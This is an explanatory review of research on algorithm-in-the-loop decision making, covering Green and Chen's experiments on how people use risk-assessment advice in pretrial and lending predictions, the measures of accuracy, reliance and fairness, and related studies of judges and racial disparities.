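# Algorithm-in-the-loop decision making: how people use algorithmic advice when the decision is theirs

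## What "algorithm-in-the-loop" means and how it was tested

In algorithm-in-the-loop decision making, a person makes a decision and an algorithm informs it. Ben Green and Yiling Chen, then both at Harvard University, introduced the framework in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They argued that researchers should judge such an arrangement by the quality of the person's decision. They ran online experiments on two kinds of decision, pretrial release and lending. Participants mostly predicted better with an algorithm's advice than without it, but they could not reliably tell good advice from bad, and they used the advice differently for black and white defendants.

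### A judge and a score

After an arrest, a US court either holds the defendant in jail until trial or releases them with an order to come back, sometimes on conditions such as a cash bond or electronic monitoring. The judge has to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Many courts also give the judge an estimate from a risk assessment, a statistical model that predicts the probability of an adverse outcome, such as a missed court date or a loan default.

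One widely used example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, it uses nine facts about the defendant, among them age, pending charges, past convictions and past missed hearings, to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for a new arrest, plus a flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide. The judge makes the final decision. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the judge typically also knows the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence and something about the defendant's family, work and housing, and may hear argument from both sides.

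Public debate about these tools has mostly been about the tools themselves. In 2016 ProPublica's *Machine Bias* examined COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment, using the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants. Defenders of COMPAS replied that it was calibrated. A model is calibrated if, among cases it gives a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome, and likewise for other risk levels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, require this to hold within each group, so that a given score means the same thing for a black defendant as for a white one.

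Both sides' numbers were correct. Chouldechova (2017) showed why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, using an identity that links four quantities: the share of a group that reoffends (*p*), the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend (PPV), the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR).

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the Broward data, *p* was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a high-risk label is right 60% of the time in both groups and the tool misses 35% of reoffenders in both. The false positive rate must then be about 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. Redesigning the score can't remove this gap while those two rates stay equal across the groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for probability scores. A score can be calibrated within each group and also give people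 with the same outcome the same average score across groups only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate.

A risk score affects a defendant only when somebody acts on it. ProPublica reported that a Wisconsin judge, James Babler, saw a defendant's high COMPAS score, rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and imposed two years in state prison. Babler later cut the sentence to 18 months, and said he would probably have given 18 months without COMPAS. An audit of the score alone would not have found the extra six months, because they came from how the judge used it.

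### Who decides, and whose performance counts

The name is a deliberate reversal of "human-in-the-loop". Green and Chen use the older term for systems in which people help an algorithm produce a better output, for instance by labelling photographs or correcting errors. In an algorithm-in-the-loop system, the algorithm helps a person make a better decision. The two arrangements therefore differ in who makes the decision and whose performance is supposed to improve. Engineers had already used "algorithm-in-the-loop" in an unrelated sense, for simulation and modelling.

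A worker who marks which photographs contain a dog, so that a model can learn to sort photographs by itself, is a human in the loop. The worker may label thousands of photographs and use real judgment on blurry ones, but the model does the eventual sorting, and its developers will measure success by how many new photographs it sorts correctly. For the judge with the risk score, the model does the arithmetic but the judge makes the ruling, so the score is useful only if it improves the rulings. A more accurate model doesn't help if judges ignore or misread it. Green and Chen (2020) therefore conclude in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, their short summary of the framework, that the outcome to evaluate is the human's decision.

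Policy writers use "human in the loop" far more loosely. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition, "human input in the algorithmic decision-making process at some level", and calls it so vague that it is practically meaningless. That definition covers the photo labeller, the judge, and a clerk who approves an automated refusal without reading it.

Other researchers have since made much the same distinction under another name. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, which does not cite Green and Chen, contrast a video recommender that takes corrections from people with a system that warns a physician against prescribing steroids to a diabetic patient. The physician can accept the warning or explain that relieving acute pain matters more, and would be treating the patient with or without the software. They call the second kind of system "AI-in-the-loop"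 and argue that the software's accuracy is a poor measure of such a system. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies their terms to AI agents, using "human-in-the-loop" for a system that acts by itself while a person supervises or approves.

A weakness of asking who decides is that the answer identifies only who has formal authority. A judge who adopts every score without examining it is still the legal decision maker, even though the model has in effect determined the ruling. The framework's value therefore depends on measuring how much advice actually influences people.

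### Three standards for the person's decision

Later in 2019, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* proposed three standards for judging the decisions people make with an algorithm's advice.

**Accuracy.** People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it, because institutions usually buy algorithms to improve prediction. A judge can meet this standard and still predict less accurately than the algorithm alone.

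**Reliability** means that people should be able to evaluate their own performance and the algorithm's, and should rely on its advice more when it is accurate and less when it errs. This calibrated reliance differs from model calibration, which is a property of the scores and doesn't depend on how people use them. Green and Chen give several reasons for this standard. Someone who cannot tell whose prediction is better has no sound way to combine the two. Courts and tool developers count on judges to override mistaken scores, which requires noticing the mistakes. Algorithms tend to err on unusual cases, and datasets often contain too few members of minority groups, so uncorrected errors may fall on those groups. People who cannot evaluate a decision may also feel less responsible for it.

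**Fairness.** A person's race, gender or other sensitive attributes should not bias how the decision maker uses the advice. This follows from the general principle that decisions should be free of prejudice. Earlier work by the same researchers also found evidence that people responded to the same kind of advice differently depending on the defendant's race, which even a perfectly calibrated model would not prevent.

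Green and Chen call the list "certainly not comprehensive". It leaves out whether the setting of a decision is just and whether algorithmic advice belongs there. A court could meet all three standards while running a pretrial system that jails too many people.

### The two experiments

Green and Chen ran their first experiment in June 2018 and reported it in *Disparate Interactions*. *The Principles and Limits* is based on their second, from March 2019. The participants in both were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, not judges or loan officers. They read short profiles of real people and estimated the chance of a bad outcome from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10. The "decisions" in these experiments were these predictions, and participants did not have to decide whether to release a defendant or grant a loan.

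The pretrial cases came from a US Department of Justice dataset of 151,461 felony defendants, arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 of the country's 75 most populous counties. Green and Chen kept adults who were recorded as black or white and had been released before trial, because outcomes are known only for released defendants. That left 47,141 people. Of these, 29.8% committed a "violation", meaning they missed court, were arrested again, or both.

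They trained a risk assessment on these records using five features: age, type of offence, number of prior arrests, number of prior convictions, and previous failures to appear. They used gradient boosted trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. In line with common practice, the model did not use race or gender, but the profiles showed both because a judge would see them in court.

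The 2018 model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.67. This means that, given one defendant who committed a violation and one who did not, the model would assign the violator the higher risk about 67% of the time. Coin-flipping would score 50% and perfect ranking 100%. The model was also calibrated for both races at every score it gave, from 10% to 60%. With a 50% cut-off, however, it produced false positives for 7.0% of black defendants and 4.6% of white defendants, the same kind of imbalance as in COMPAS. On these measures, the model resembled those used in US courts, as Green and Chen intended. Its advice was therefore helpful but far from authoritative, with plenty of errors for an alert person to catch.

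The 2018 experiment had 554 participants after excluding people who failed attention or comprehension checks. Each participant saw profiles of 25 defendants drawn at random from a pool of 500. A control group of 250 saw only the profiles, while a treatment group of 304 also saw the model's prediction, rounded to the nearest 10%. In an exit survey, participants reported how confident they were in their predictions, and the treatment group also reported how accurate and fair they thought the algorithm was.

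For the 2019 experiment, Green and Chen retrained the pretrial model on the same features (average AUC 0.66) and added a second setting, loans. The loan cases came from Lending Club, a company that publishes anonymised records. Of the loans it issued in 2015, 206,913 had been either fully repaid or defaulted on, and 25.9% of these were defaults. The loan model had an average AUC of 0.71 and used seven features: the applicant's income, credit score and home ownership, and the loan's size, interest rate, length and monthly payment. The records didn't include race, gender or age, so Green and Chen could test the fairness standard only in the pretrial setting.

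This time there were 1,156 participants in the pretrial setting and 732 in the loans setting. Each saw 40 cases from a pool of 300, under one of six randomly assigned conditions:

| Condition | What the participant sees and does | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Reads the profile alone and predicts | Decisions before risk assessments |
| RA Prediction | Reads the profile and the model's prediction, shown as a number, and predicts | The usual way of presenting a score |
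| Default | As in RA Prediction, but the answer form is already set to the model's prediction; the participant can change it | Rules that presume the score is right and make judges justify an override |
| Update | Reads the profile alone and predicts; then sees the model's prediction for the same case and predicts again | Forming a view before taking advice |
| Explanation | As in RA Prediction, plus a note of which features pushed the model's prediction notably up or down | Calls for explainable models |
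| Feedback | As in RA Prediction; after each answer, learns what actually happened in that case | Training for the people who use the tool |

Baseline and RA Prediction are the controls, and the other four conditions are possible reforms. Participants in 2018 seemed to count a long arrest record twice, once through the score and once in their own judgment. To address this, Explanation adds a note that the score already accounts for the record, which might stop them from counting it again. Feedback is the least realistic of the six conditions because judges don't learn the outcome of a release immediately after ordering it.

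### The prediction score

Both experiments grade every prediction with the same formula, where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not:

prediction score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

A participant who predicts a 30% risk earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if nothing happens and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if the outcome occurs. Green and Chen call this the Brier reward or Brier score. Forecasters more often use "Brier score" for the squared error itself, where lower is better.

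The error is squared so that participants do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. If a participant believes the risk is *q* and reports *p*, their expected score is 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes the risk is 30% can expect a score of 0.79 if they report 30%, 0.75 if they report 50%, and 0.70 if they report 0%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper when the forecaster's true belief is the one report that maximises the expected score.

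Participants received $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 that rose with their score, and the tutorial explained the incentive. In the 2019 experiment, a perfect prediction paid five cents, so a participant who always believed the probability was 30% but reported 50% would expect to lose only about eight cents over all 40 cases.

The scale is also more compressed than it looks. A person who answered 50% every time would score exactly 0.75, and one who answered 30% every time, without reading any profiles, would average about 0.79 on the 2018 pool of defendants, 0.78 on the 2019 pool and 0.81 on the loans.

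## Accuracy and reliability: whether advice helps and whether people know when to follow it

In the 2018 experiment, seeing the model's prediction helped participants predict more accurately, but on average they would have done better by copying it. Participants who saw the prediction had an average score of 0.786, compared with 0.756 for those who saw only the profiles and 0.807 for the model alone. With a 50% cut-off, false positives were 17.7% for unaided participants, 14.8% for advised participants and 10.1% for the model.

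Green and Chen found that 23.7% of the advised participants beat the model over the 25 cases each of them saw, while 64.1% did worse. In the exit survey, 156 people described how they had used the score. The ten who simply followed it averaged 0.81, the nine who ignored it averaged 0.77, and those who mixed it with their own judgment averaged 0.79. The first two groups are very small, but the order is consistent with the main result.

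These scores were also modest. Unaided participants barely beat the 0.75 that anyone can earn by always answering 50%, and the advised group did about as well as someone who always answered 30%. The advice may therefore have helped partly by giving people a sense of how common violations are.

### Gain, and why presentation mattered

To compare the conditions in the 2019 experiment, Green and Chen calculated the gain, the share of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm that people close when they see its advice:

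gain = (advised score − unaided score) / (algorithm's score − unaided score)

In the loans setting, unaided participants averaged 0.757, participants in RA Prediction, who saw the score as a plain number, averaged 0.802, and the algorithm averaged 0.823. Participants in RA Prediction therefore achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement, (0.802 − 0.757) / (0.823 − 0.757) = 0.68.

| Condition | Pretrial score | Pretrial gain | Loans score | Loans gain |
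|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
| Feedback | 0.751 | 0.01 | 0.779 | 0.33 |
| RA Prediction | 0.774 | 0.46 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
| Update | 0.782 | 0.60 | 0.813 | 0.82 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |

Default and Explanation did not differ significantly from RA Prediction in either setting.

Update, in which people predicted once before seeing the advice and once after, did best, though its lead over RA Prediction was very small (3% to 5% of a standard deviation, statistically significant). Roughly 70% of Update's improvement over Baseline was already present in participants' first predictions, which averaged 0.772 in the pretrial setting and 0.799 for loans, although both groups had the same information about the case. Green and Chen attribute this to people having learned from the algorithm's earlier predictions. In the loans setting, the first predictions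 improved sharply after a single case.

Participants who received feedback, learning the outcome after each prediction, did worst. In the pretrial setting, 42.9% of them gave the same answer as the model on their first case, but only about 26% did on later cases. Their answers had moved towards the ends of the scale. After the first case, answers of 0% became 1.8 times as common in the pretrial setting and 2.8 times as common for loans. The feedback showed only whether the bad event had happened, and many participants seem to have concluded that a good prediction should be equally definite. The prediction score penalizes this heavily when the prediction is wrong, as an answer of 0% scores zero if the bad event happens.

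The explanations showed which features were behind a model's prediction, but they did not help anyone check it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve joint performance only when they make checking easier. If an AI draws a path out of a maze, a person can trace the path to confirm that it works. A participant who is told that a defendant's prior arrests raised the score can't check the prediction this way, because whether the defendant will return to court is still unknown.

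Green and Chen also expressed these differences as equivalent changes in the model's performance. Within RA Prediction, a participant's score on a case rose by about one point for every point in the model's score on that case. On that basis, switching from RA Prediction to Update in the pretrial setting had the same effect as making the model 0.91% better, and switching to Feedback had the same effect as making it 2.52% worse. The gap between the best and worst conditions was equivalent to a 3.4% change in the model's performance in the pretrial setting and 4.3% for loans. These gaps are large, since the model's entire lead over unaided people was about 7% of its score in one setting and 8% in the other.

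The comparison is rough, though, because most of the range comes from the harm done by the Feedback condition, which no court could reproduce. Everyone also saw the same model, so the conversion relies on differences between cases rather than between models. People and models both score well when the likelier outcome occurs, so their scores would rise and fall together even if a better model changed nobody's prediction.

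### Three tests of reliability

Green and Chen measured the abilities behind the reliability standard one at a time: judging oneself, judging the algorithm, and following better advice more.

Participants were poor judges of their own performance. In 2018, those who reported more confidence had made slightly worse predictions (p = 0.019). In 2019, Green and Chen tested the relationship between confidence and performance in the five advised conditions in both settings. There was no significant relationship in eight of the ten tests. In the other two, the Default and Update conditions in the loans setting, more confident participants performed worse.

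Participants were no better at judging the algorithm. In 2018, each participant saw a different sample of defendants, so the algorithm's average score ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across participants. Their ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to these differences. In 2019, seven of the ten tests again showed no relationship between participants' ratings and the algorithm's performance, and three showed a negative one.

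This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The model was the same for everyone, so these differences came from which cases a person drew and how those cases turned out. Participants outside the Feedback condition never learned the outcomes, so they had little to base a rating on. Those in the Feedback condition did learn them, but their ratings were no more accurate.

For the third ability, Green and Chen needed a measure of reliance. They called it influence:

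influence = (participant's prediction − unaided prediction) / (algorithm's prediction − unaided prediction)

Suppose people without advice predict a 50% risk for a defendant and the algorithm predicts 30%. A participant who sees the advice and answers 40% has moved halfway, so the influence is (0.4 − 0.5) / (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.5. The influence would be 1 for an answer of 30% and 0 for an answer of 50%. In the Update condition, the unaided prediction is the participant's own first answer. In the other conditions, it is the Baseline group's average answer, which makes the measure noisier because someone who would have answered 30% without advice still gets an influence of 1.

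In 2018 the average influence was 0.61, so people gave the score more weight than their own view. Participants' reports of how much the score had influenced them matched the measured influence (p < 0.0001), but this awareness did not mean they could tell when they should rely on the advice.

Green and Chen tested for calibrated reliance by comparing the influence of the advice on each prediction with the algorithm's prediction score for that case. If people follow good advice more than bad, influence should rise with the score. It did so in one of the ten combinations of condition and setting (Explanation for loans). Influence fell as the score rose in three others (RA Prediction, Explanation and Feedback in the pretrial setting), and the remaining six showed no significant relationship. Explanation thus had opposite results in the two settings, so its success with loans is hard to generalize.

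### What the calibration test can show

The problem with this test is that the algorithm's score for a case depends on an outcome nobody knew at the time of the prediction. Fok and Weld illustrate the general objection with two identical loan applications that receive identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. If reliance is appropriate only when the advice turns out to be right, which Fok and Weld call outcome-graded reliance, the lender should have followed the advice once and rejected it once, with no way to tell the two cases apart. They prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which reliance is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what was known at the time.

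The objection extends to Green and Chen's test. Suppose the algorithm gives two applicants a 30% risk of default, and that 30% is the best estimate anyone could make. That prediction scores 0.91 for the applicant who repays and 0.51 for the one who defaults. A sensible participant follows the advice equally in both cases, for example by always adopting a good model's prediction, and the analysis then shows no link between reliance and the quality of the advice.

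Random outcomes alone would not explain the three negative results, but the way the score varies with predicted risk might. A well-calibrated model averages 0.91 on cases where it predicts a 10% risk but only 0.75 where it predicts 50%, because cases near 50% are harder to predict. If participants were less willing to accept low-risk predictions, they would seem to rely less on better advice, whether or not they could spot mistakes. The calibration results are therefore weak evidence that people can't recognise bad advice. The evidence that they use advice poorly is stronger, because it rests on the simpler fact that they would have scored higher by copying it.

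In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish relying on AI too much or too little from relying on it in the wrong cases. An outcome-graded measure combines these two problems. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 100 cases, and the AI's answer is the better choice in 70 of them, given the available information. Someone who follows the AI all 100 times relies on it too much. Someone who follows it 70 times has the right overall level of reliance, but may still follow it in 20 of the 30 cases where their own answer is better and reject it in 20 of the 70 where the AI's is better.

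Their method compares a real person's average payoff, *B*, with the payoffs of two ideal decision makers. One always chooses whichever has the higher expected payoff, the AI's advice or the person's own judgment, and earns *R*. The other ranks the cases equally well but must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, and earns *R*ₘ. The difference *R* − *R*ₘ is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little, and *R*ₘ − *B* is the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both losses by the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case instead of always following the same source.

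Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI too often, but this accounted for little of their loss. Almost all of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another, which resembled Green and Chen's experiment, Fogliato and colleagues had people estimate defendants' risk of re-arrest, some of them before seeing the algorithm's advice. Predicting first reduced the loss from relying on the advice too much or too little, but the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad was slightly higher. This suggests that a procedure like Update can improve how much people rely on advice without helping them see which advice is wrong.

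When nearly every case is unique, the framework's benchmark, which is estimated from the data, can amount to knowing the outcomes in advance, and the original problem returns. Guo and colleagues therefore grouped similar cases and repeated the analysis, and their conclusions held. The framework also assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't directly fit Green and Chen's experiments, where people could choose any prediction between their own and the algorithm's.

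### How much was there to add?

Participants could have done little better than copy the model, because they had almost no information that it lacked. The loan profiles contained only the features the model used, and the pretrial profiles added only race and gender. The model had also learned from tens of thousands of records how the shared features relate to outcomes. The experiments show that people fail to copy the model even in these conditions. But a judge may know that a defendant has just found a job or missed the last hearing because of a hospital stay, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether people with such useful private knowledge would override a model at the right moments.

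Guo and colleagues found the same limitation in Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision maker would have gained very little from knowing a participant's answer as well as the AI's.

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the Update data. They found that people's first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and that seeing the advice made the prediction worse in 32% of those. On this reading, constant advice was eroding people's strengths. But "more accurate" here means closer to the outcome, so some of those 36% must have been luck. A person who answers 0% whenever a calibrated model says 30% will be closer 70% of the time but score worse on average.

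Noti and Chen's remedy was to let software decide when to give advice. They trained a second model on the unaided predictions from the 2018 experiment. This model used a defendant's profile, the risk score and the person's first answer to estimate whether the score was likely to be closer to the outcome than that answer. If so, the system showed the score, and the person could revise their answer. Otherwise the first answer stood. They tested this on 1,096 Mechanical Turk workers, using the 2019 risk model and the same 300 defendants.

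Participants with no advice scored 0.719. Those who always saw the advice after making a first prediction, as in Update, scored 0.770, and those who saw it only when the system selected the case scored 0.781. The algorithm scored about 0.80. The selective system gave advice in 37% of cases, and people responded to it much more strongly, with an average influence of 0.81 compared with 0.32 when they always saw advice. Scarcity may explain some of this difference, because among participants who received advice at random moments, those who happened to receive it less often followed it more.

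When predictions above 30% were classed as high-risk, selective advice reduced false positives from 38.0% to 22.9% compared with constant advice, but raised false negatives from 41.8% to 51.4%. It met the reliability standard only indirectly, because the system determined when the algorithm should be followed. Results could therefore improve without people getting better at recognizing this themselves.

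### Whether the pattern has held

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) later found the same main accuracy result on a much larger scale, combining 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

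The average covers two opposite results. When the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). When the person was better, the two together did better than either alone (+0.46). Both results appeared in one set of experiments that used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. In Green and Chen's experiments, as with the hotel reviews, the AI outperformed the people, so their results may not apply to experts who outperform their software.

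The overall pattern is the same with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis*, published by the same team in October 2026, is a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data, which cover 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the better of the person or the AI alone, though the second figure rests on only 171 results. Crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, which is another reason not to assume that Mechanical Turk results apply to professionals. Explanations were associated with larger improvements over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. The human checks on the automated process were small, and the studies varied widely.

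Recent experiments on helping people judge when to follow advice are mostly discouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI that gave separate advice for each type of input, with explanations, raised appropriate reliance (following correct advice and overriding wrong advice) from 61.8% to 66.9%. Since the AI was right 75% of the time, people who always followed it would have scored 75%. A 400-person experiment described in the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not make reliance more appropriate, because people also became warier of good advice.

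*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to mostly wrong AI advice nearly eliminated participants' willingness to withhold an answer and made them more confident but less accurate. Paying participants for accuracy helped only partly.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison with Green and Chen's Feedback condition. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an adviser, usually a language model, instructed to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the last conversation, it argued against the participant's own answer.

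When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a good record persuaded 67% of them and one with a bad record persuaded 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants were no more likely to be persuaded by the model with the better record. Feedback probably helped here but did harm in the 2019 study because the questions were different. A reasoning question has one correct answer, so getting it wrong is evidence against the adviser, whereas a defendant's return to court after a 30% risk score is not evidence that the score was wrong.

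Even with feedback, people learned mainly about the adviser, not about its individual claims. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, after GPT-4.5 had been wrong four times in a row, it still persuaded 61% of participants on a question they were unsure about. Across all groups in that experiment, the model was no more persuasive when its answer was true than when it was false.

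## Racial disparities in the use of advice, and changes in how people weigh risk

Green and Chen's third standard, fairness, concerns how people use advice, so an audit of the model can't show whether it is met. Suppose a well-calibrated risk assessment gives a black defendant and a white defendant the same 30% risk. A judge who accepts the 30% for the white defendant but raises it to 40% for the black defendant still treats the two unequally. Green and Chen call such unequal responses "disparate interactions", and they could look for them only in the pretrial cases.

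### Measuring unequal responses

Their first measure compares the influence of the score on predictions about black and white defendants. In the 2018 experiment, when the score was lower than the average unaided prediction, its influence was about equal for both races (0.61 and 0.60). When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants (p = 0.02), meaning that participants were more willing to raise their estimates for black defendants.

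The second measure, deviation, is the participant's prediction minus the algorithm's. The two predictions were the same in 40.8% of cases for both races. The participant's was higher for 30.0% of black defendants and 22.0% of white defendants, and lower for 29.2% and 37.2%, respectively. On average, participants' predictions were 2.4 percentage points above the algorithm's for black defendants and 0.2 points below for white defendants.

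The 2019 experiment produced the same pattern. In all five conditions with advice, Green and Chen found that scores above the unaided prediction influenced predictions more for black defendants, and the difference was significant in three (RA Prediction, Update and Feedback). In RA Prediction, where participants saw the score as a plain number, the influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. In Update, where they predicted before and after seeing the score, the gap was smaller, at 0.07. Scores below the unaided prediction lowered predictions more for white defendants, but this difference was significant only in Update, where it was 0.05.

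Average deviations were also higher for black defendants in every condition. The gap was significant in every condition except Update, where it was 0.6 percentage points (p = 0.053). It was 2.3 points in RA Prediction and 4.1 in Feedback. In Update, the influence measure starts from each participant's own first answer, so it ignores any racial gap already present in that answer, which gives Update an advantage. The deviation measure uses final answers, so it is better evidence that Update reduced the disparity.

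The large gap in Feedback may be partly due to the choice of cases. In the pool of 300 defendants, 39.9% of black defendants and 21.3% of white defendants had committed violations, a much wider difference than in the full dataset (33.1% and 25.6%). Participants who learned each outcome therefore saw black defendants commit violations almost twice as often as white defendants, and some may have adjusted their later answers accordingly.

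### How large the gap is

The influence figures make the disparity look larger than it is. The two measures are linked by a simple identity:

influence = 1 + deviation / (algorithm's prediction − unaided prediction)

If participants answer two points higher for black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, influence rises by 0.08 when the score is 25 points above the unaided prediction, and by 0.33 when it is only six points above. Green and Chen excluded cases where the score and the unaided prediction were less than five points apart, which removed 112 of the 500 defendants in 2018. But among the remaining defendants with scores above the unaided prediction, the average distance was only 11 points, and the racial gap in influence was significant only where the distance was about ten points. The identity also means the two measures are not independent findings, since both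 depend on how high participants' answers were.

In the 2018 study, a higher score raised the average prediction by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a modest difference that was not significant (p = 0.076). The difference was significant (p = 0.003) when Green and Chen treated every prediction as a separate observation, but that test probably overstates the evidence because each participant made 25 predictions and many participants judged the same defendants.

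The advice also improved accuracy about equally for both races. In 2018, advised participants closed 58.7% of the gap between unaided people and the model for black defendants, and 59.7% for white defendants. Advised participants had a false positive rate of 18.3% for black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants, but the rates for unaided participants and for the model were also higher for black defendants. The experiments therefore suggest that people have a small, consistent tendency to rate black defendants higher relative to the score, but not that the advice made predictions about black defendants worse.

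### Race or criminal record

Green and Chen also found that, among defendants whose score was above the unaided prediction, the score had more influence if the defendant was black, even after accounting for criminal record and type of offence. It also had more influence if the defendant had more prior convictions or had been arrested for a violent crime.

Race itself had no significant effect on participants' deviations from the score. Participants went further above the score for defendants who were younger, had more prior arrests and convictions, had missed court before, or were accused of violence. The model had already used these facts, so participants were in effect counting them twice. Black defendants in the 2018 pool had an average of 4.2 prior arrests, compared with 2.4 for white defendants, and 33.0% had previously missed court, compared with 19.3%.

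Green and Chen call double-counting an indirect racial bias, because they count errors that fall more heavily on one race as bias. It isn't bias in the narrower sense of treating people differently because of their race, since a white defendant with the same record would get the same increase. Their case is reasonable because the model's prediction already included a weight for a long record, estimated from the data. The additional increase mostly made predictions worse, and black defendants received more of it.

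The two kinds of bias call for different remedies. Hiding a defendant's race might stop people from responding to it directly, but they would still double-count the record. Even the Explanation condition, meant partly to prevent double-counting, left a significant gap in deviations. Asking people about their reasoning would probably reveal little. In the 2019 pretrial experiment, only 4.4% of participants said they had considered race, and 2.2% said they had deliberately ignored it.

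The evidence that participants responded directly to race rests on the unstable influence measure, so it is weaker than the evidence for double-counting. The experiments may still understate direct bias in court. Participants read the word "black" or "white" in a short profile, whereas a judge also learns the defendant's name and may see their face.

### Evidence from judges

The most detailed evidence on judges comes from Kentucky. Judges there decide bail after a short phone call with a court officer. Before June 2011, the officer could already tell them whether a risk assessment rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk. That month, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

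In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used about 142,000 cases to compare how decisions changed for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, who received a recommendation, and for high-risk defendants, who did not. The recommendation increased release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for black defendants. Before the law, black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received this kind of release at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about ten points more likely to receive it.

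Most of this racial difference arose from variation between judges, although it looks like a disparate interaction. Kentucky's judges work in particular counties. In more than half of the counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are black, while in a handful more than 30% are. When Albright's analysis allowed for each judge responding differently to the recommendation, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with more black defendants had followed the recommendation less often, for defendants of both races. Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same law also traced racial differences to variation between judges.

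Green and Chen's participants all drew their cases at random from the same pool, so this explanation can't account for the gap in their experiments. The Kentucky result shows that a statewide recommendation can widen a racial gap even if no individual judge responds to the same advice differently depending on the defendant's race, so it doesn't confirm that judges do. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed counties may have expected less political protection from following the recommendation. The revised paper, Albright (2025), focuses on the overall effect of recommendations and no longer reports results by race in its main text.

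Bo Cowgill's 2018 working paper on Broward County, Florida, examined the cut-offs between COMPAS risk categories, where defendants with nearly identical scores receive different labels. According to Green and Chen, Cowgill found that judges penalised black defendants more harshly than white defendants for crossing into a higher category. This more closely resembles the 2018 experimental finding that a high score counted for more when the defendant was black.

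Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2019) found a comparable difference by social class when they asked 340 judges to make simulated sentencing decisions with or without a risk assessment. Seeing the assessment made judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a wealthy one, as Green and Chen (2021) report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. This is evidence that professional judges can also respond unequally to advice, although the decisions were hypothetical and the experiment was about class, not race.

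### Predicting a risk and deciding what to do about it

The assessment might have changed the judges' sentences in that experiment by changing how dangerous they thought each defendant was, or by making danger matter more to them than other considerations. Comparing decisions with and without a score can't separate these explanations.

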